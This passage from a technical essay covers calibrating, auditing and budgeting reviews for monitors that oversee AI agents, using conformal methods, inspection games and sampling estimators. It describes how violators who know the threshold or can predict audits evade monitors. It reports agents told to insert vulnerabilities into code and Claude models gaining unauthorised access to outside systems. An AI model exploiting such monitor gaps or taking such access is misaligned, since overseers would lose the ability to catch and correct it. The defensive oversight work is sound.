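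and runs the umbrella algorithm on these scores instead of the ordinary ones. A violator who starts from x and submits any version in the set gets a score of at least S_min(x). The monitor can therefore miss the altered violation only if S_min(x) is below the threshold, and the umbrella algorithm limits how often that happens. The limit holds even if the violator knows the threshold, provided that the original violations still resemble those in the calibration set.

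This protection raises the false alarm rate. In the bell-curve example with 200 calibration violations, the typical false alarm rate was 16%. If the permitted changes can lower every violation's score by half a standard deviation, the threshold has to fall by the same amount, and the false alarm rate rises to about 30%. If they can lower it by a full standard deviation, the monitor flags about half of all harmless runs.

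The operator also needs the true worst-case score or a number that is certainly no higher. Trying many versions and taking the lowest score found isn't enough, because a violator may find a lower one. The method is therefore practical for small, well-defined sets of changes, but nobody can list every rewording of a long transcript. The method also offers no protection against a violator who commits a different violation.

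### Moving the threshold after every violation

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a method that uses its past errors to adjust how conservative it is as new data arrive. If labels are prompt and correct, the method limits the average error over time on any sequence of examples.

The simplest version for a monitor moves the threshold directly. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1. Let τ_t be the threshold in force when violation number t arrives, and let m_t be 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 if the monitor flags it. The update is

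$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \eta\,(\alpha - m_t),$$

where η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.05, each catch raises the threshold by 0.0025 and each miss lowers it by 0.0475, so one miss cancels the effect of 19 catches.

The bound on misses takes three steps to derive.

1. The threshold can never fall as low as −η. At zero or below, the system flags everything, so the next violation is a catch and the threshold rises. From above zero, a single miss lowers it by less than η.
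2. Adding up the first T updates gives τ_{T+1} = τ_1 + η(αT − M), where M is the number of misses so far.
3. Solving for the miss rate and using step 1 gives

$$\frac{M}{T} = \alpha + \frac{\tau_1 - \tau_{T+1}}{\eta T} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{\tau_1/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

This argument holds wherever the scores come from, so it covers a violator who knows the current threshold and chooses each violation accordingly. With a starting threshold of 0.6 and η = 0.05, the monitor can miss at most 13 violations more than the 5% limit allows. The miss rate is then at most 7.6% after 500 violations and 5.3% after 5,000. A smaller step η keeps the threshold steadier but raises the maximum number of extra misses, to 121 when η = 0.005.

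Gibbs and Candès's version adjusts the target percentage instead of the threshold. For a monitor, the operator sets the threshold so that a share α_t of recent violations falls below it, and updates α_t by the same rule. With a 5% target and their step size of 0.005, by the argument above, there can be at most 11 extra misses. They tested the method on forecasts of share-price volatility with a 10% limit on errors. For four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed method had clearly failed on them, the adaptive method's error rate stayed close to 10% over two-year windows, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Nothing was trying to make the forecasts fail, so this tested how the method handles sudden change, not how it handles an opponent.

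*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to any system with a single setting that controls how cautious it is. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, and it doesn't have to fall steadily as the system becomes more cautious. The system only has to be *eventually safe*, meaning that if the setting stays cautious enough for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is within the limit. The 1 in the bound then becomes K. For example, if agents that are already running keep the old threshold for the next nine violations, K is ten and the operator has to allow for nine more misses.

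In a simulation of a robot crossing a crowd, the robot avoided collisions when the step size was large enough. With a step size near zero, the robot adapted too slowly and hit people.

### A good average reached by bad means

An operator could keep missed violations to 5% in the long run without looking at the scores, by flagging everything until the monitor has caught 19 violations and then clearing everything until it misses one. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani et al., 2022) rules out this trick with a stronger requirement. The error rate must be close to the target within every group on a list fixed in advance, and also among the examples that received each threshold. The alternating rule fails this requirement because it misses every violation that arrives while its threshold clears everything.

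For a monitor, the groups could be data thefts and destructive deletions, so that good results on deletions wouldn't hide missed thefts. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each example after seeing everything before it, but it is approximate, with an error of order 1/√n for a group of n examples. No method can do much better, because chance alone produces differences of that size. With 100 violations and a true miss rate of 5%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) aims for the same two properties with a fixed calibration set, so future violations must again resemble past ones.

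*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods. To turn these into a limit on the error rate, it assumes that a small change in the setting causes only a small change in the probability of error. A violator who knows the threshold can break that assumption, because all the violations might score just below the threshold.

### Misses that nobody reports

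All these methods depend on the company knowing when the monitor has missed a violation. If the company labels only the runs the monitor flags, every violation it sees is one the monitor caught, so the update rule only raises the threshold. Starting from 0.6 with η = 0.05 and α = 5%, the threshold reaches 1.0 after 160 catches. The monitor then misses nearly every violation, but the recorded miss rate is still zero.

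Researchers have studied related problems in which the learner sees only some of the labels. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a system that returns a set of documents to a user, who can point out the right one only if the set contains it. They prove that the method's total shortfall against the best possible rule grows more slowly than the number of examples, if the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) extends the approach to adversarial data.

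These results don't carry over directly to monitors. The system gets feedback about its mistake when the user can't find the right document, but a violation that the monitor clears looks just like the thousands of harmless runs it clears. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) comes closer to what an operator can do. Its method receives each label with a fixed probability, whatever the prediction, and the paper proves a limit on errors for adversarial data. For a monitor, this amounts to auditing runs at random, including cleared ones. If the operator audits 1% of runs, each miss found has to count as about 100 misses, so the threshold either moves in huge jumps or adapts very slowly.

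### One miss can be too many

A long-run average also gives little information about any single violation. Even if the operator weights misses by harm, missing a source code leak with the maximum loss of 1 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average over 500 violations.

Setting α to zero doesn't solve this. The update rule then never raises the threshold and lowers it after every miss, so the monitor still has to miss a violation before the threshold changes. With a large enough step, the monitor would miss one violation and then flag everything forever, but that first miss could already have caused unacceptable harm to the company.

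### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply conformal decision theory to AI agents. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, an agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility U(a). One of the options is always a safe fallback a₀, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. A group of weaker models, the overseers, also score every option. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the fallback,

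$$\Delta(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)\bigr|,$$

where q_i is the score from overseer i. The system carries out the action with the highest value of U(a) − λΔ(a). After each step it observes the loss ℓ_t, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless action in the simplest case, and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

A larger λ means more caution, the opposite of a higher threshold. Overman and Bayati assume that the fallback never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. With finitely many situations and actions, there is then some value λ̄ above which the system always picks the fallback. The same argument as for the threshold shows that after T steps the average loss is at most

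$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

This holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses. But the extra term depends heavily on the overseers. Suppose the agent's utility advantage for a harmful action is at most 1, λ starts at zero and η is 0.1. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least 1, the system can have at most 11 losses beyond the limit. If some harmful actions look innocent enough that their penalty is only 0.1, it can have up to 101. Overman and Bayati construct an example in which the agent takes the harmful action at every step until λ has risen high enough, so a better proof could not remove this dependence.

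They tested the method on 300 programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each task. For the most thorough patch, the agent had a 50% chance of being told to insert a vulnerability. The least thorough patch served as the fallback. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch, each seeing only the patch and four random files from the project. The table's third column is the second divided by 55%, the share of tasks with a sabotaged patch.

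| Target (α) | Tasks where the system chose a sabotaged patch | Share of sabotaged patches chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 2% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 9% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 18% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 31% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 100% | 29.0% |

The results followed the targets closely, but the targets limit violations as a share of all tasks, not the miss rate. At the 5% target, 9% of the sabotaged patches got through. At that target, the system also solved only 2.3 percentage points more tasks than it would have by always choosing the fallback.

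A second test used text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark with labels for unethical actions. In one game, the violation rates over 100 steps were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. At the 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight. Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few for the extra term to disappear at the strictest target.

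Neither test included a violator who adapted to the controller. On SWE-bench, the instructions to insert vulnerabilities were ready before the run, and Overman and Bayati replayed the same saved patches and scores at every target. In the other test, the probability of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The method's violation rate stayed within about two points of the target, while the rate for a majority vote with an adjustable threshold went well above it. This shows that the method can handle a sudden change, but only the theorem supports the claim that it can handle a violator who adapts.

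The theorem assumes that the system learns the true loss after every step. If reports arrive up to D steps late, the bound allows D more losses. Random errors in the reports average out over time, but systematic errors can keep the true violation rate above the target permanently, for example if the judge who reports losses overlooks the same subtle violations as the overseers. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that labels are often sparse and that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

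### Audits as a deterrent

A violator who weighs up consequences may stop if the risk of getting caught is high enough. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*. Suppose a violator knows the monitor well enough to get a violation cleared, but can't predict which cleared runs the company will audit. They gain g if nobody finds the violation and lose L if an audit does. If the company audits each cleared run with probability p, the violation pays on average only if (1 − p)g is greater than pL. It stops paying at

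$$p^* = \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

For the company's 95,545 cleared runs, this gives the following audit rates.

| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Audit probability needed | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | about 47,800 |
| 9 times | 10% | about 9,600 |
| 99 times | 1% | about 960 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | about 100 |

These figures assume that auditors always recognise a violation. If they recognise only 80% of violations, the company has to audit 12.5% of cleared runs instead of 10%. The choice of runs to audit also has to be unpredictable. If the violator can tell which runs the company will audit, they can misbehave in the others with no chance of being audited.

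If deterrence works, audits find nothing, which gives the company an incentive to cut them to save money. Suppose an audit costs $50 and finding a violation prevents $10,000 of harm. Judged one at a time, audits are worthwhile only if more than 0.5% of cleared runs are violations. If the company can't commit to an audit rate in advance, then in equilibrium the violator misbehaves in 0.5% of runs and the company audits at p\*. The company can do better by publicly committing to a rate slightly above p\*, but it then has to keep auditing through long periods in which it finds nothing.

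Deterrence doesn't work on violators with little to lose. An outsider who can open a new account after every ban has an L close to zero, so the company would have to audit almost everything. The same is true if one success is worth more than any penalty, as it might be for someone stealing a company's most valuable model. An agent that oversteps by mistake isn't weighing consequences. It is unclear whether the prospect of retraining or shutdown influences an AI model's choices the way a fine influences a person's.

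The same inequality can apply during training, even if the model doesn't fear punishment. If trusted audits penalise violations often enough that they earn less reward on average than good behaviour, training tends to make violations rarer. But it also selects for violations that the auditors fail to recognise.

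## Limited audit budgets: reading the flags and checking what was cleared

The people who do the audits usually also have to read the monitor's flags. In the running example, the monitor flags 4,455 of the company's 100,000 runs and clears 95,545. A team that can read 1,000 runs can read less than a quarter of the flags, and each cleared run it checks leaves one more flag unread.

The limits on misses described so far cover only whether the monitor flags a violation. A flag that automatically blocks the run can prevent harm even if nobody reads it, but when a flag only queues the run for review, leaving it unread has the same effect as missing the violation.

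### Reading only some of the flags

Suppose the team reads 1,000 of the 4,455 flagged runs at random. It can expect to find about 107 of the 475 violations among them. The other 368 stay in the queue and the monitor has already cleared 25, so about 79% of violations go unread. In general,

$$\text{share of violations not caught} = 1 - (1-m)\,r\,s,$$

where m is the monitor's miss rate, r is the share of flagged violations that someone reads, and s is the share of those that the reader recognises. The methods for choosing a threshold limit only m.

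A stricter threshold can leave more violations unread. Suppose the scores of violations and non-violations follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 3.4 standard deviations apart, which reproduces the company's 5% miss rate and 4% false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold until the monitor misses only 1% of violations raises the number of flags to about 14,700. The team would then read a random 7% of the flags, so 93% of violations would go unread.

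Reading the highest-scoring runs first leaves far fewer violations unread. In the same example, the top 1,000 runs contain about 406 violations, so 19% of violations go unread instead of 79%. This works only if scores above the threshold still separate violations from harmless runs. A monitor that outputs only yes or no provides no ranking, and one that rates runs from 0 to 10 may give thousands of runs the same rating.

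### When the miss limit and the review limit conflict

Reading only the 1,000 highest-scoring items has the same effect as raising the threshold, so the operator should calculate the miss rate at that higher threshold. They can then tell whether a target is feasible before promising it.

1. From the calibration violations, find the highest threshold that meets the limit on misses.
2. From recent traffic, which needs no labels, find the lowest threshold at which the flags fit the team's capacity.
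3. If the capacity threshold is at or below the miss threshold, any threshold between them meets both limits. If it is above, the target is infeasible with this monitor and this team.

With 200 calibration violations and α and δ both at 5%, the miss threshold would typically produce about 8,400 flags, far more than the 1,000 the company can read. At the capacity threshold, about 38 of the 200 calibration violations would score too low and go unread. The exact binomial bound gives an upper limit of 24% on the miss rate. This bound is valid because the company chose the threshold from traffic, not from the calibration violations.

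The company can therefore report with 95% confidence that at most 24% of violations go unread when it reviews 1,000 of every 100,000 runs. It can also report that a 5% limit would take about 8,400 reviews. This seems much more useful than setting a 5% limit and leaving many of the flagged runs unread. To lower the 24% limit, the company needs more reviewers, a better monitor or a stronger model to filter the flags. If traffic grows and the team still reads only the 1,000 highest-scoring runs, the threshold rises, so the company has to repeat the calculation.

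### Random audits of cleared runs

The 24% limit still depends on future violations resembling the calibration set. A random audit of cleared runs doesn't require this, because the sample comes from the traffic being checked. It works even if violators have adapted to the monitor, as long as they can't predict which runs the company will check. The result applies only to the period the company sampled.

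Suppose the team audits n of the N cleared runs and finds no violations. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, the number of misses M satisfies

$$M \le N\,(1-\delta^{1/n}) \approx \frac{3N}{n} \quad\text{at } \delta = 5\%, \qquad \text{miss rate} \le \frac{M}{M+F},$$

where F is the number of violations among the flagged runs. The table gives the results for the company, assuming that reviewers have also read every flag and found all 475 violations there.

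| Cleared runs audited, with none found to be violations | Most misses consistent with this | Limit on the miss rate | Chance of such a result if there are 25 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 286 | 38% | 77% |
| 3,000 | 95 | 17% | 45% |
| 5,000 | 57 | 11% | 26% |
| 11,450 | 25 | 5% | 4% |

(Since the team samples without repeats from a fixed batch, an exact calculation lowers the last requirement to about 10,400.)

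The last column shows why few operators will certify a 5% limit this way. A monitor that misses exactly 5% of violations would almost never pass the audit of 11,450 runs. Even one that misses five violations, about 1%, would pass only about half the time. Finding one violation in an audit of 1,000 runs raises the limit from 38% to 49%.

If the team hasn't read all the flags, it has to estimate F as well. Reading 1,000 random flags and finding 107 violations would establish only that all 4,455 flags contain at least about 394 violations. With δ split between the two estimates, the limit on the miss rate after 1,000 clean audits becomes about 47%, and the team has done 2,000 reviews in total.

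Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses about an AI model, that it produces harmful outputs at a rate p or at half that rate. After n harmless outputs, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} .$$

At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean tests halve the odds and 458 cut them to a tenth. At 0.1%, 520 clean tests only multiply the odds by 0.77. Below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve them. Kaur compared eight published test suites with these requirements and found the suites adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

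The same formula applies to audits. Suppose the cleared runs contain either 25 misses or half as many. If 1,000 audits find no violations, the odds of the higher number fall only slightly, to 0.88 times their previous value. Cutting those odds to a tenth would take about 17,600 clean audits. At rates this low, finding one violation is stronger evidence than a clean result, since it multiplies the odds by about 1.75.

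Kaur recommends a more discriminating test, because running more of the same test soon exceeds the audit budget. In one invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean tests at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign succeeds equally often against both models, its result provides no evidence about which one was tested. An operator could similarly look for misses where the monitor is probably weak, but this search cannot estimate the overall miss rate.

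### Labels from flags alone

Many companies will have labels mainly for flagged runs, which by definition include no misses. Estimating the miss rate from these labels leads to what medical researchers call *verification bias*. If doctors order the definitive test only for patients whose screening result was positive, the screening test appears to miss nobody. Companies can use labels on flagged runs to count the caught violations that a higher threshold would miss, but not the violations that the current threshold already misses.

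Adding some cleared runs fixes this only if the operator weights them properly. Suppose the operator reads every flag and audits a random tenth of the cleared runs, finding on average 475 violations among the flags and 2.5 among the audits. Counting them equally gives a miss rate of 0.5%. But each audited run represents ten cleared runs, so the 2.5 misses represent 25, and the miss rate is 5%. This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, divides each finding by the chance that the operator would have checked that run.

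Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, applied this method to "scanners". These are language models that read transcripts of AI agents taking a benchmark test and look for faults in the test, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They weighted the results to estimate the rates for all transcripts.

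They calculated that measuring a scanner's recall requires about 100 confirmed violations, which would give a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way if the true recall is 85%. Finding 100 violations by random checks would take about 1,000 transcripts at a base rate of 10%, and about 20,000 at the company's base rate of 0.5%.

Mohl and colleagues sampled flagged transcripts more often but still had trouble finding 100 violations of each kind, so their estimates were rough. A scanner based on GPT-5.4 missed an estimated 30% of leaked-answer violations (95% interval 16% to 42%) and 26% of broken-tool violations (0% to 58%). An operator measuring a monitor's recall would face the same shortage of confirmed cases, although these violations were faulty tests rather than misbehaving agents, and nobody was trying to hide them.

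### Auditors who overlook violations

The calculations so far assume that an auditor recognises every violation. If auditors recognise only a share s, a clean audit limits the violations they would have recognised, and the limit on all violations is higher by a factor of 1/s. To rule out a violation rate of θ or more, the number of clean audits has to be at least

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1 - s\,\theta)} .$$

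For a 5% violation rate, Mohl and colleagues recommend about 75 clean transcripts if human graders recognise 80% of violations, and about 120 if a scanner recognises half. At δ = 5%, the formula gives 74 and 119.

The effect of auditors' mistakes on the miss rate depends on where they make them. Suppose they find 475 violations among the flags and none in 1,000 audits of what the monitor cleared. If they recognise 80% of violations in both groups, there could be up to 357 misses instead of 286, and about 594 flagged violations instead of 475. Both counts rise by the same proportion, so the limit on the miss rate stays at 38%. However, the violations that a monitor clears are probably subtler than the ones it flags. If auditors recognise 95% of flagged violations but only 50% of cleared ones, the limit rises to 53%. If auditors never recognise a certain kind of violation, no number of audits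 can limit its miss rate.

The company can estimate s by mixing known violations into the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers recognise 45 of 50, the company can say with 95% confidence that they recognise at least 80% of violations like those. This also takes reviewers' time, and the planted violations have to be as subtle as real misses.

What reviewers see beforehand matters too. In the scanner study, graders of the final test set could see the scanner's output. A reviewer who has just read that a transcript looks fine may check it less carefully, which would hide misses. But Mohl and colleagues also found some faults that reviewers would have struggled to spot without the scanner's help. It may be best for reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the monitor's explanation, and then be allowed to revise that judgement.

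Auditors can also mistake harmless runs for violations. At the company, 1,000 random cleared runs contain 0.26 violations on average, so an auditor who misjudges one harmless run in 1,000 would report about four false misses for every real one. Each false miss would add almost 100 to the estimate of missed violations. The company should get a second opinion on every miss an auditor reports, which takes little extra work because there will be so few.

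### How companies check their monitors

Even the companies with the most data find it hard to estimate reliably how many violations their monitors miss on real traffic. OpenAI reportedly said in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives on its real internal traffic. Its monitor had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, but employees are more likely to notice obvious misbehaviour.

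By October, OpenAI was testing its layered system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, through audits of current internal traffic, and by red-teaming. According to a press summary, the system sends the next reviewer a random 5% of the runs that its activation probes did not flag. At the company in the example, that would be about 4,800 cleared runs. If the reviewer made no mistakes and found no violations, there would be at most about 60 misses, for a miss rate of at most 11%. If the reviewer were another model that recognised only 60% of missed violations, the upper limit on the miss rate would rise to 17%.

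According to the same summary, OpenAI's system caught between 79.6% and 91.4% of recorded incidents, depending on the alert level. The smallest number of incidents that fits both percentages is 93, of which the system would have caught 74 at one alert level and 85 at the other. If there were 93 incidents, the exact binomial upper bounds on the miss rate at 95% confidence are 29% and 15%, respectively. These bounds apply to violations that resemble the recorded incidents. Someone had to notice an incident for it to be recorded, so the set probably contains too few hard-to-notice violations.

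Simulated attacks avoid that problem, but the measured miss rate depends on who writes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. A larger set of attacks written in the same way would give a more precise figure, but not necessarily one closer to the miss rate on real violations.

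An audit also needs a complete list of what to audit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent that helped search for those transcripts had missed a group that included the fourth case. Random audits of the 141,000 could not have found that case because it wasn't among them.

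Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. Random audits would have been of little use. Even if auditors had checked 100,000 random transcripts from the 472 million that the first scan set aside and found no violations, those 472 million could still have contained up to about 14,000 incidents. The search relied on the assumption that a model can't break into an outside system over the internet without leaving some trace of internet access. When a rare violation must leave a trace, searching for the trace is much more efficient than sampling.

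### Getting more from each audit

Most violations don't leave such a clear trace, but the monitor's score gives some idea of where the misses are. In the bell-curve example, the misses would be distributed as follows.

| Cleared runs | Number of runs | Misses among them | Best share of 1,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the threshold | 5,000 | 15 | 266 |
| Next closest | 10,000 | 7 | 257 |
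| All the rest | 80,545 | 3 | 477 |

The operator can take a separate random sample from each band, which is called *stratified sampling*. To make the estimated total as precise as possible, the number of audits in each band should be proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)},$$

where N_h is the number of runs in band h and p_h is the share of them that are violations. The operator has to guess p_h beforehand. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

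For the company, this split cuts the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses from 49 to 33. A uniform sample would need about 2,250 audits to do as well. The estimate is still very rough, though, because its standard deviation is larger than the true number of misses, which is 25.

*Importance sampling* takes the same idea further by giving every run its own audit probability π_i, which rises with its score. If y_i is 1 when the audited run i is a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of misses is

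$$\hat M = \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i} .$$

This is correct on average as long as no run has a probability of zero. If the bell curves are right, the best choice of probabilities makes 1,000 audits worth about 3,200 uniform ones.

But these methods weaken the guarantee from a clean audit. In the table, the team audits 477 of the 80,545 runs furthest from the threshold. If all the misses are in that band, a clean result is consistent with up to 504 misses, compared with 286 for a uniform sample. Without assumptions about where the misses are, a clean uniform sample gives the strongest guarantee. Uniform sampling also protects better against a new kind of violation with unusually low scores.

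*Prediction-powered inference* uses a stronger model in place of some of the human labels. The model judges all N cleared runs, people audit a random n of them, and the audits correct the model's total:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} (y_i - f_i),$$

where f_i is the model's prediction for run i. If the model is usually right, the corrections are small and vary little, so the estimate is more precise than the audits alone would give. The operator can also multiply the predictions by a constant to give a poor model less influence. With the best constant, and when violations are rare, each audit is worth about

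$$\frac{1}{1 - \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}$$

ordinary ones, where precision is the share of the model's accusations that are correct.

The gain can be small for a monitor. Suppose the stronger model identifies 15 of the 25 misses and wrongly labels only 0.1% of the harmless cleared runs, or about 96, as violations. Its precision is 14%, and each audit is worth only 1.09 ordinary ones. Without the constant, the method is about four times worse than ignoring the model, because most of the corrections are for false positives.

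The company would do better to treat the stronger model as a second monitor. Reviewers could read all of the roughly 110 runs it flags, finding 15 violations that the first monitor missed, and use the other 890 audits on the remaining cleared runs. The resulting estimate would be as precise as one from about 2,200 uniform audits.

*Active anytime-valid risk control* combines unequal audit probabilities with the kind of betting test used earlier to detect a broken limit. To show that the omission rate is below θ, the operator starts with one dollar and, after each cleared run, multiplies it by

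$$1 + \lambda\left(\theta - \frac{a_i\,y_i}{\pi_i}\right),$$

where a_i is 1 if the team audited run i and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. As in the earlier test, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars if the omission rate is really θ or more, so the operator can check after every audit and stop as soon as it gets there. They can also change the audit probabilities along the way, provided they set each one before seeing the label. Running the test for several thresholds at once shows how far they can safely raise the threshold.

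The test still needs thousands of audits. The bet λ can't be much larger than the smallest audit probability, because otherwise a single miss could leave the operator in debt. With uniform probabilities and the largest possible bet, it takes about 11,450 clean audits, as before, to show that there are at most 25 misses, and one miss loses all the money. With half that bet, a miss only halves the money, but showing the same bound takes about 22,900 clean audits.

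| Method | Value of one audit in the example, in uniform audits | Is the guarantee valid for any sample size? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random audit | 1 | Yes, with the exact binomial bound |
| Three bands by score | 2.25 | Only with a separate exact bound for each band, sharing δ |
| Audit probability set by score | up to 3.2 | Not with the usual bell-curve interval |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.09 | Not with the usual bell-curve interval |
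| Stronger model as a second monitor | 2.2 | Yes, with the exact binomial bound on the remaining runs |
| Active anytime-valid risk control | depends on the bets and probabilities | Yes, and the operator can stop at any time |

The bell-curve interval is particularly unreliable here because an audit of 1,000 runs will usually find no misses, making both the estimate and its apparent margin of error zero. Weighted estimates and prediction-powered inference also have bounds that hold at any sample size, but these bounds depend on the largest possible weight and lose much of the gain from using those methods.

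### Splitting the budget

Random audits of cleared runs catch few violations for the time they take. In the bell-curve example, the run with the 1,000th-highest score has about a 7% chance of being a violation, while a random cleared run has a 0.026% chance. An operator who always chose the run more likely to be a violation would never audit a cleared one, and so would never find out if the monitor had stopped working. Operators therefore have to set aside time for audits in advance.

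Suppose the company can review 2,000 of its 100,000 runs each month. It could divide them as follows.

1. **Check whether the target is feasible.** Compare the capacity threshold with the miss threshold, and if the two conflict, report the limit that the team can actually meet. A 5% limit is out of reach here, because even with perfect knowledge of the scores it would take 4,455 reviews.
2. **Set aside 500 reviews for random audits.** Draw them uniformly from all the runs that nobody is going to read, including low-scoring flagged runs as well as cleared ones. Five hundred audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation if 0.6% of those runs are violations, so in a single month they will detect only a severe failure.
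3. **Use 100 reviews for labels.** Fifty go on known violations planted in the queue, to measure how many the reviewers recognise. The other 50 go on checking examples in the calibration set or adding new ones from complaints and incidents. At this rate, the company can recheck 200 calibration violations every four months.
4. **Spend the remaining 1,400 on flags, highest scores first.** These should contain about 428 of the 500 violations.
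5. **Record how each run was chosen.** Violations that reviewers found by reading the highest scores can't go straight into the calibration set, because they would make the threshold too high. They need inverse-probability weights. A violation from the random audit stands for about 197 runs, and one from the flags that the team reads in full stands for only itself.
6. **Add up the audits over time.** Choose the dates for calculating the limit in advance, or use a betting test to look more often.

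If the company used all 2,000 reviews on the highest scores, it would catch about 446 violations a month instead of 428. It therefore misses about 18 more violations a month by using some reviews for audits and label checks.

In return, the company gets a limit that doesn't rely on old calibration data, but the limit is of little use at first. After one month with no violations found in 500 audits, the limit on the share of violations that go unread is 58%. After a year, the company has done 6,000 audits and can expect to have found about four violations. The limit for the year is then about 26%, while the true share is 14%.

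The company should budget review time in hours, not runs, because reading a cleared run may take much longer than reading a flagged one, where the monitor has pointed to a suspicious step. After a model update or the launch of a new tool, it makes sense to move some time from reading flags to auditing cleared runs for a few weeks. If an audit finds a miss, reviewers should look for similar runs straight away. They can count any violations from that search as caught but should leave them out of the audit estimate, because the search wasn't random.
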